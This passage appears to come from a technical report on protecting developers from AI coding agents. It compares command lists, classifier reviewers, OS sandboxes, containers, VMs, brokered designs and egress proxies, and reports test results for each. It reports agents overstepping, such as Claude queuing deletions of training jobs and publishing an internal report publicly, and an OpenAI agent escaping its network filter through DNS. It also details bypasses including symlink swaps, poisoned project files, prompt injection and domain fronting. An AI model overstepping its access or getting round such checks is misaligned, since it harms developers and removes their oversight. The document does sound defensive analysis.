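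A command's text doesn't determine what the program will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that removes old build files and rebuilds the project. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only the build folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history. A command list has to treat both cases the same way because the command is identical.

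Denylists can also miss other commands that have the same effect as a forbidden one. Chen and Lin (2026) found in *One Goal, Many Commands* that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 denylists published on GitHub were fragile, depending on the class of bypass tested.

An allowlist is safer than a denylist when its author forgets a command, because the missing command leads to a prompt or a refusal. But an allowlist restricts the agent only as much as the programs on it do. For the agent to work without interruption, the list has to include the test command, which runs whatever code the project contains.

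Denylists still offer some protection against honest mistakes. An agent that isn't trying to get around a rule will usually pick the most common command for the job, and the list's author most likely thought to forbid that one. An attacker who can choose the command can pick a less common one that the list may not cover.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer is a second model that decides on actions a person would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic made its version, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the path of a tool call:

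1. Tools that only read or search files run without review, and so do actions covered by the developer's narrow allow rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and everything else go to a classifier, a model that gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
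4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the action again and reasons it through before giving a final answer.
5. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

The classifier applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or searching for spare credentials. By default, it trusts only the repository the agent is working in.

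The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the outputs because they can contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans the outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. In the running example, the classifier doesn't receive the stranger's comment, but it can compare the request to repair a test with a command that would upload a credentials file, which plainly isn't part of that repair.

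With this design, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the developer never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it. The classifier also takes the developer's messages as evidence of consent, even when an attacker wrote them, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic has since told the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, even if the developer asks. A developer who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

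### What the error rates mean

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed about 17% of the cases of overstepping. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

The usefulness of those rates depends on what share of actions are bad, which nobody knows for an ordinary laptop. The table assumes that either 10 or one of every 1,000 actions should be blocked. It also shows the results if Anthropic used the quick answer alone, which misses only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones.

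| Bad actions in 1,000 | Reviewer | Bad actions blocked | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Quick answer only | 9.3 | 0.7 | 84 | 10% |
| 10 | Quick answer, then reasoning | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4 | 68% |
| 1 | Quick answer only | 0.93 | 0.07 | 85 | 1% |
| 1 | Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.83 | 0.17 | 4 | 17% |

Adding the reasoning step more than doubles the number of bad actions that get through, but without it the agent would be mistakenly blocked about once every 12 actions. Even with the step, five out of six blocks are mistakes if one action in 1,000 is bad. That is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a mistaken block.

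The misses add up across a company. Suppose 100 developers each run an agent that takes 100 reviewed actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is bad. The reviewer would stop about eight bad actions a day and let one or two through.

The 17% is also a rough estimate, based on about nine misses in 52 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed.

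In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but the classifier could treat those words as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It warned that someone who already reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode.

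### Newer tests

The experiment with the testers suggests that few people review that carefully. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, and rejected only six that it allowed.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, although they caught 13.6% overall. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot as well, so adding a tired human as a second check after an automated reviewer helps less than the separate rates suggest.

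Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test of 128 ambiguous infrastructure tasks, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. In ordinary programming, a bad edit waits in version control until someone reads it, but an edit to files that describe running servers may take effect much sooner. The 17% and 81% figures come from different kinds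 of case, and the 81% probably matters more to a company whose agents manage infrastructure than to one whose agents only repair tests.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, has a narrower role because Codex normally works inside a sandbox and Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

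The reviewer thus approves about 99% of requests, more than people do, so its value depends on which ones it refuses. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection that would run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

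OpenAI made the opposite choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can run read-only checks of its own. It can therefore check whether a job number is real, but an attacker's text can also reach it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. If a user wants to overrule a refusal, the approval is much narrower than "don't ask again". It covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

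Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with every permission check switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so the test shows little about what auto mode added. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the Auto-review results may already be out of date.

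### Reviewing effects instead of text

Both companies' reviewers have to predict what a command will do. Wu and colleagues built a reviewer, Caper, that finds out by running it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network disabled, and records which files it changes, which credentials it reads and which connections it attempts. A model compares a short report of these effects with the developer's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

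The test of Caper used 102 purpose-built tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, at 6.7% compared with 14.8% to 21.2%.

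Caper can undo changes only inside the container. It works well for the agent's test runs, but it can't undo a push to GitHub or a change to a live server, so a reviewer has to judge those actions in advance.

### Actions that are permitted but unwise

If a file or network boundary lets the repair session push a branch, it allows the push whether the branch contains the repair or a copy of customer records. A reviewer, however, can compare the push with the request.

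Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped all three. Claude presumably had the access each action required, and removing that access would also have blocked legitimate work.

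*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes what can happen when nobody makes that judgement. Developers had asked agents to attach screenshots to their proposed changes, and the agents put the images where anyone could see them. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub. A rule that allowed GitHub and blocked everything else would have let all of them through. Auto mode now checks whether a push or pull request is going to a public or a private repository, because files that are fine in a private repository may be a leak in a public one.

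Even so, auto mode would not review an edit that removes the failing test, because the file is inside the project. The colleague who reads the pull request would have to decide whether to accept the edit.

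## Isolating the agent's files and programs

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, so nobody has to predict the command's effects from its text. If code run by the project's test suite tries to open the AWS credentials file on the example laptop, a sandbox can block it, whichever test or package the code comes from.

### How a sandbox restricts a command

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or network connection. It does this with requests known as system calls, which the kernel normally allows or denies based on the program's user ID. A sandbox adds a second set of rules for chosen processes, and the kernel grants a request only if both sets allow it.

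With the sandbox on, a shell command in Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code turns the developer's settings into rules about which folders the command may read or write and which network hosts it may contact.
2. It starts the command through the operating system's sandboxing tool, which applies the rules before the command's own code runs.
3. Every process that the command starts inherits the rules, so a test runner can't shed them by launching another program.
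4. When a process asks for something outside the rules, the kernel refuses and the program receives an error such as "Operation not permitted".
5. Claude Code passes the error to the model, which can try another approach or ask to run the command again outside the sandbox.

The last step, retrying the command outside the sandbox, is a deliberate exception for tools that don't work inside one. Depending on the permission mode, either the developer or auto mode's classifier decides whether to allow the retry. If permission checks are switched off, nobody reviews it. Anthropic warns that a standing rule approving a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

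### Operating-system profiles

On macOS, coding agents use Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. The harness writes a profile, a list of rules such as "allow writing below this folder", and the kernel applies it to the process. Apple has marked the command that starts Seatbelt as deprecated, but agents on macOS still depend on it, as Commey notes in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026).

Linux has several tools that each provide part of this isolation. Bubblewrap runs a process with some folders read-only or missing, and can also remove its network access. Landlock lets a program without administrator rights restrict its own access to folders, along with that of everything it starts. It grants access folder by folder, so it can't hide one `.env` file inside a project that the agent is otherwise allowed to read. Seccomp filters system calls by type, and harnesses usually combine it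 with a tool that controls file access.

Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, with Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found the same arrangement. Claude Code uses bubblewrap and an optional seccomp filter. The filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Some of these sockets belong to services with far more power than the agent should have. Anthropic warns, for example, that allowing Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine.

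With all these tools, the process still runs on the laptop's own kernel. If that kernel has a flaw that the permitted system calls can trigger, the process may escape its restrictions no matter how carefully the developer wrote the rules.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own file system and its own view of running processes. Ordinary containers still share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a 2024 flaw in runc, the software that many container systems use to start containers. The flaw left a reference to a host folder open, which a crafted container could use to reach the host's files. The maintainers fixed it, but agent sandboxes built on runc inherit flaws of this kind.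 In one benchmark from the survey, testers planted known container weaknesses, and capable models found and exploited them.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Its Sentry component handles the container's system calls itself, and its Gofer component handles the container's files, so the host's kernel receives far fewer kinds of request from the container. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), containers started from the same image may still share files on the host, and differences in access time can leak information between them.

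gVisor also slows programs down. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Those agents mostly waited for a model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so the delay hardly mattered. A coding agent that builds a large project reads many more files and would probably notice it.

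A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A process that takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. *Tracekit Box* starts a separate virtual machine for each job with Firecracker, a system for small virtual machines, because its designers consider this the strongest isolation that starts fast enough.

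The table compares the options. The start-up times are approximate and come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about a Linux sandbox for agents.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Other costs | What it covers in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system profile | The kernel and every file the rules allow | 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Some developer tools fail inside it | Shell commands in Claude Code and Codex |
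| Ordinary container | The kernel and any mounted folders | 300 ms (Docker) | Someone has to build and update images | Everything started inside it, which can include the harness |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel, mounted folders and sometimes image files | 200 ms | Slower system calls and file access | Code that claude.ai runs on Anthropic's servers |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, simulated devices and any mounted folders | 100 ms (Firecracker) | A second system to maintain, which the host's security software can't see into | Code that Claude Cowork runs on the user's computer |

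Mounted folders, the host folders that a container or virtual machine can access, often matter more than the type of boundary. If a developer mounts the whole home folder in a virtual machine, the session can still read the cloud login stored there. Claude Cowork mounts only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. A user can make a mount read-only or allow edits but no deletions.

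The first version of Cowork ran both the harness and code execution inside the virtual machine, so no component outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness out, left only code execution inside, and judged the loss of security minimal. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some had to reach databases on the host. Those servers now run like any other program the user has installed.

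### What Claude Code and Codex isolate by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, shell commands can read almost the entire computer, but they can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they can't contact a network host until someone approves that host. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. On other systems, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the developer has set it to stop instead.

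Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that hides the AWS folder from shell commands doesn't hide it from the built-in reading tool. A permission rule that denies reading the folder applies to both the tool and shell commands, because Claude Code merges such rules into the sandbox. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, have the developer's full access. To put shell commands, built-in tools and hooks behind one boundary, the developer has to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine.

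OpenAI says that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access starts switched off and the sandbox typically limits the agent to the current project. In a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, the standard profile lets the agent write to the project and temporary folders but keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only. When macOS can't enforce the rules, Codex refuses to run the command. The sandbox doesn't cover connectors, tool servers or browser tools, which have separate controls. Claude Code's sandbox has much the same gap.

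The defaults matter because many developers never change them. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox. Its evidence is anecdotal, and the claim can't be true of people who use Codex with its default sandbox, but it is plausible for products that leave the sandbox off by default.

Developers have a reason besides security to turn on sandboxing. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing stops, and Anthropic's engineers may not be typical. Still, refusals in Anthropic's experiment fell as prompts accumulated, so developers probably answer eight prompts more carefully than 50.

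Anthropic also insists that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. With unrestricted network access, a command can send out whatever it can read. If it can write anywhere, it can gain network access by altering a program or settings file used outside the sandbox.

### When a name hides a different file

Suppose a project's `config.txt` is a symbolic link to `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords. A rule requires the agent to ask permission before reading `.env`. When the agent tries to read `config.txt`, the check finds no rule against that name, and the operating system follows the link and opens `.env`. The agent can read the passwords without asking because the check tested only the requested name, without resolving the link.

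The remedy is to follow the link first and apply the rule to the file it leads to. Cowork does this before checking whether a path is inside the user's folder. In July 2026, however, security researchers at Wiz reported that six other coding assistants would write through a link in the project to a file in the developer's home folder, while the approval dialog showed only the link's name.

Commey argues that many attacks on coding agents have this form, and finds the same gap in five places:

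| What the check approved | What the action used |
|---|---|
| A file path | The file that the path leads to |
| The text of a command | Everything the program does when given those options |
| The files in a repository | Settings that git finds there and acts on |
| A new file in the project | A program that another tool later runs |
| A request that a person reviewed | The request as it stands when it is carried out |

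Following the link before the check isn't enough if something can change the link afterwards. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An agent can create the conditions for one by starting a program that is still altering files when the agent's next request arrives. Rashidi's survey includes a test of 66 tasks in which agents acted on information that had since changed. Three combined defences, which included rewriting prompts and monitoring for changes, reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%. A system that controls the file operation itself can do better, because it can confirm that the file it has opened is the one it approved.

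### How Zero-Trust Agent Cells work

In October 2026 Commey published Zero-Trust Agent Cells, a design based on that idea, with a working version for macOS. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the harness and all the code they run.

The whole agent runs in a sandbox called a cell. It can load its own program, read a signing key and connect to one socket, but it can't open even the project's files. For everything else it has to ask a broker, a separate program outside the cell that carries out requests about files, programs and the network. The broker handles each request in six stages:

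1. It checks the request's signature and makes sure that nobody has sent the same request before.
2. It works out which object the request refers to, following any links, and notes the identifying number that the file system gives each file.
3. It compares that object with the policy, which can allow the request, deny it or require a person's approval.
4. If the policy requires approval, it holds the request until a reviewer answers.
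5. It carries out the request. For a file, it opens each folder on the path in turn, refuses to follow links, and checks that it has reached the file it approved.
6. It records the outcome in a signed log, where altering an entry would be detectable.

The default policy has 26 rules about files. Reading a file likely to contain credentials needs approval, and so does writing a file that another tool might run. When the broker starts a program, such as Python, it runs it in a second sandbox generated from the same rules. That program can't use the network, start other processes, or do anything that would need approval in a direct request.

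An approval covers one request by one cell, on the object the broker found, and it expires after ten minutes or one use. If the agent asks for `config.txt`, and that file is a link to `.env`, the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. If someone points the link at another file afterward, the approval no longer applies. An approval for a git commit also covers only the exact changes staged at the time, so the agent can't get a spelling correction approved and then add something else. Claude Code's "don't ask again" instead approves the same text indefinitely.

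### The 74 attacks

Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks on a small Python project. Each attack had its own test of success based on actual effects, such as a marked secret appearing in a server's log or a file changing outside the project. The comparison included direct access with no defence, an allowlist of tools and commands, and the same allowlist with a sandbox around commands. The sandbox, which resembled those in current products, let programs read anything on the computer but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and it blocked network access.

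| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeeded with direct access | Succeeded with allowlist | Succeeded with allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded with full system | Held for review by full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that another tool runs later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
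| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The command sandbox stopped programs from writing outside the project or opening connections. It failed elsewhere because programs could still read credentials, no rules protected sensitive files inside the project, and the agent's own process was not confined. Claude Code's documentation describes this last weakness. Confining the agent was also essential to Commey's system. With the broker in place but no sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded.

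Both successful attacks on the full system sent a secret to a network address the policy allowed, in a form the broker's scan for secrets didn't recognise. File rules can't stop this if a session is allowed to both read the secret and contact the address.

The suite also reproduced ten incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, affecting products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. All ten attacks succeeded against the allowlist, and six succeeded against the command sandbox. The full system blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced how each incident worked but did not run the actual products.

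### How much the results prove

The totals are somewhat unfair to the simpler set-ups, because eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the allowlist and command sandbox have no signatures or approvals to test. Even without those eleven, the command sandbox failed to stop 45 of 63 attacks, while the full system still failed to stop only two.

The 14 attacks held for review raise a more serious doubt, because they fail only if a person refuses them. When Commey removed the approval requirement, 18 more attacks succeeded, the biggest change from removing any single defence. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 12 of the 14 would go through, bringing the total that succeed against the full system to 14. Reviewers might do better here, since they would see `.env` where a normal prompt might show `config.txt`.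 The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many attacks they would refuse.

One person designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran the test. Rashidi criticises this practice across the field, where papers usually test a defence against attacks that its own authors invented. The survey also found no common test for isolation and access control. Commey's study avoids that problem by running several designs against the same attacks, but its command sandbox only approximates the real products.

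Scripted attacks suit a test of containment, because such a test has to assume that the agent has already been taken over, but they can't show what a capable model might try when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle. The test also used only one Mac and one small project, and it didn't include an ordinary coding agent. Commey hasn't built a Linux version, which would be harder because Landlock can't exclude single files.

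Commey found eight flaws in the system while building it, and seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, an approval covered the wording of a request but not the file, so it stayed valid after a link had changed. In another, the broker treated two spellings of a folder's name as different when the editor would treat them as the same. The final version fixes all eight, but there are probably more, because Commey made the same mistake seven times despite knowing exactly what to look for, and extending the tests kept revealing new cases.

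The system also prevents some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, and four of seven longer workflows. The simpler set-ups completed everything. The failures came from programs that needed to start other programs, Python virtual environments, and an unsupported form of git commit. An agent could fix the failing test, run it and commit the change, provided the tests don't start other processes. Git has no network access here, so the agent would have to push the branch with the broker's web-request tool or leave the push to the developer.

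Speed is less of a problem, because a developer waiting seconds for a model wouldn't notice these delays. A request that does nothing takes 4 milliseconds, and starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.

### Sandlock, a lighter design for Linux

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents that run many short commands on a developer's machine. It needs no administrator rights and no container image. The kernel directly enforces rules that the developer can set in advance, such as which folders a command may write to, using Landlock and seccomp. A supervisor program outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on what a program is doing at the time.

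The supervisor has to prevent a program from changing a request after it has been checked but before it is carried out. If the supervisor inspected a network address and then let the program's request continue, the kernel would read the address again from the program's memory, where another part of the program could have replaced it. Sandlock therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Before inspecting the arguments of a new command, it freezes every process that could alter them.

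Sandlock can also tighten its rules during a run. Installing packages needs the network, but running the tests usually doesn't, so a harness can remove network access when the test runner starts. File changes can go to a temporary layer, which the harness later keeps or discards.

On a six-core Linux machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, and running the command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its unconfined speed. Network messages that pass through Sandlock's supervisor take 55 microseconds for a round trip instead of 20, but a call to a model takes far longer than either.

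The evidence that Sandlock contains an attack is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and contacting a forbidden host, and all ten gave the result the rules required. The checks show that the rules work when a program makes a plain request, but they are weak evidence that the rules would stop an attacker who looks for gaps between them. Wang and Zheng also trust the harness, which Commey treats as hostile, and exclude kernel flaws. They still recommend small virtual machines when an attacker shares a machine with other customers.

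### Files that run after the session

A session can cause harm outside its sandbox without breaking out of it. Code editors, git and build tools run commands they find in some of the project's files, and they do so with the developer's full access. If a compromised session writes such a file, the sandbox allows it because the file is inside the project. The commands then run outside the sandbox when the developer later opens the folder or uses the tool.

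All eight of Commey's attacks of this kind got past the command sandbox. The full system blocked three and held the other five for review. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that the company Pillar Security had already found the pattern in four coding agents from three vendors. In Pillar's view, an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. One reply was that the flaws are hard to exploit because a developer must first trust a poisoned repository. Pillar answered that developers use these agents for working on other people's repositories.

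Vendors have responded by making certain files read-only. Claude Code's sandbox now protects its own settings, shell startup files in the project, the settings folders of two popular editor families, and the parts of a repository that can make git run commands. OpenAI's standard profile for Codex protects the `.git` and `.codex` folders, and OpenAI advises developers in its documentation to treat changes to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive. Commey's imitation sandbox had no such rules, so its eight-out-of-eight result probably overstates how badly Claude Code would do today.

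These protections are lists that someone has to extend whenever a tool starts running another kind of file. Commey's rules look for the files that make a folder executable, so they still work if the folder is renamed, but they cover only the tools Commey knew about.

No list can protect the test files in the running example, because editing them may be the task. If the agent puts harmful code in a test, it runs with the developer's access the next time the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. Running the tests inside the sandbox until someone has read the changes limits the damage on that laptop, but not on colleagues' machines or build runners.

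### Code that runs before the developer trusts a folder

Rashidi found two entries in the US government's vulnerability database for serious flaws that let a repository act before Claude Code had asked whether the developer trusted it. One flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let a project's code run and affected versions before 1.0.111. The other, rated 7.5 and fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious repository extract data, including the developer's Anthropic API keys, while the project was loading.

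A container around all of Claude Code would have limited what a hook that ran at start-up could reach, but a sandbox for shell commands would not have, because hooks run outside that sandbox. Anthropic now advises anyone building a similar product to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request arriving from the internet.

Other coding agents besides Claude Code also have flaws in their harnesses. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required each attack to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. They excluded attacks that only persuaded the model to write something bad and attacks that needed permission checks switched off.

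### The example laptop in a sandbox

The table shows what shell commands could reach while the agent repairs the failing test, assuming nobody approves a retry outside the sandbox. In the middle column, the developer has told Claude Code to block the four credentials. The virtual machine contains the project folder and the programming tools, but no credentials.

| What was in reach before | Claude Code's sandbox, default settings | The same sandbox, credentials blocked | Virtual machine with the project only |
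|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Read and edit, except protected settings | Read and edit, except protected settings | Read and edit |
| The developer's other files | Read | Read | No access |
| GitHub token for 40 repositories | Read | No access | No access |
| Cloud login with production rights | Read | No access | No access |
| Package-publishing token | Passed to every command | Removed from the command's environment | No access |
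| SSH key | Read | No access | No access |
| Network connection | Hosts that someone has approved | Hosts that someone has approved | Whatever the virtual machine's settings allow |

The default settings stop the agent from damaging the other files but not from reading them, so a command can still print the cloud login into the conversation. A few lines in a settings file can prevent this by blocking access to the credentials, but the developer has to remember every place where a secret is stored. The virtual machine starts with none of the developer's files, so the agent can't read a forgotten key in another project.

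None of the three arrangements handles the pull request well. With the GitHub token blocked or absent, the session can fix the test but can't open the pull request. Even with a readable token, GitHub's `gh` tool may fail to make secure connections inside the sandbox on macOS. Anthropic's documentation suggests running `gh` outside the sandbox in that case, but `gh` then has the developer's full access and saved login, so the session can reach all 40 repositories again.

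## Limiting where the agent can send data

Even if a sandbox hides all four credentials, the agent still has to read the project's source code to repair the test, and the company may want to keep that code private. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking data it has permission to read.

In Lampson's example, a customer gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote. Ordinary access rules can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but they can't stop it from sending the data it received to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence. With a coding agent, the developer corresponds to the customer, the compromised session to the service, and the stranger who planted the comment to the service's owner.

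Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data. Storage channels are files or other stored data that the program writes and an outsider later reads. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its service, in which it can encode extra information. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

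Forbidding a program to call any other program would prevent it from leaking data, but Lampson thought that rule impractical. He proposed instead letting it call only programs that are confined in the same way or that the customer trusts not to leak. A developer can't confine GitHub or a package registry, so the agent should contact only sites the developer trusts, listed in an allowlist of network hosts.

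Lampson also suggested letting the customer dictate what the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels or, with less overhead, limiting how much information the covert ones can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channels would slow it unreasonably. For coding agents, the legitimate channels are hard to close too, because much of the agent's ordinary work is sending data to other people's services.

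### Why file limits and network limits need each other

File rules can't protect source code that the agent has to read, so network rules must. Network rules also depend on file rules, because a command that can write anywhere can alter a program or settings file used outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file isolation but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that this isn't fully safe even when the list of network hosts is locked, because the lock covers only commands inside the sandbox. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's files, so a copied repository can't turn off file isolation.

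### How an egress proxy checks a connection

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes network connections for the processes inside it and checks each one against a set of rules. For example, if the tests need a package that isn't on the laptop, the package manager tries to fetch it from the npm registry through the proxy, which checks whether the rules allow that connection.

The package manager must have no way to reach the internet except through the proxy. An environment variable can point programs to the proxy, but a program can ignore it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox therefore removes direct network access and leaves one local socket that leads to the proxy. Docker's agent sandbox blocks connections that don't use the web protocols its proxy supports.

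The proxy then compares the requested host with the allowlist. If `registry.npmjs.org` is on the list, the request continues. Otherwise, the proxy refuses the request or someone has to approve the host. In Claude Code, the developer usually decides, but in auto mode the model names the hosts a command needs and the classifier reviews them.

Next, the domain name system (DNS) turns the host name into a numerical address. The lookup itself can leak data, because the name in the query reaches servers that the domain's owner controls. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover. An approved name can also lead to a private address inside the company or to a cloud provider's metadata service, which may return credentials. The address can also change between the check and the connection,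 much as a symbolic link can change after a file check. *Tracekit Box* handles all three problems by making lookups on the host machine. It doesn't look up an unlisted name until someone has approved it, refuses private and metadata addresses even if the allowlist includes them, and connects to the same address it checked.

Most connections are encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. The client normally sends the site's name unencrypted at the start, then again inside the encrypted request. The two names can differ, and some large hosting services deliver the request to the site named inside it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that exploiting this mismatch, known as domain fronting, can sometimes bypass Claude Code's filter.

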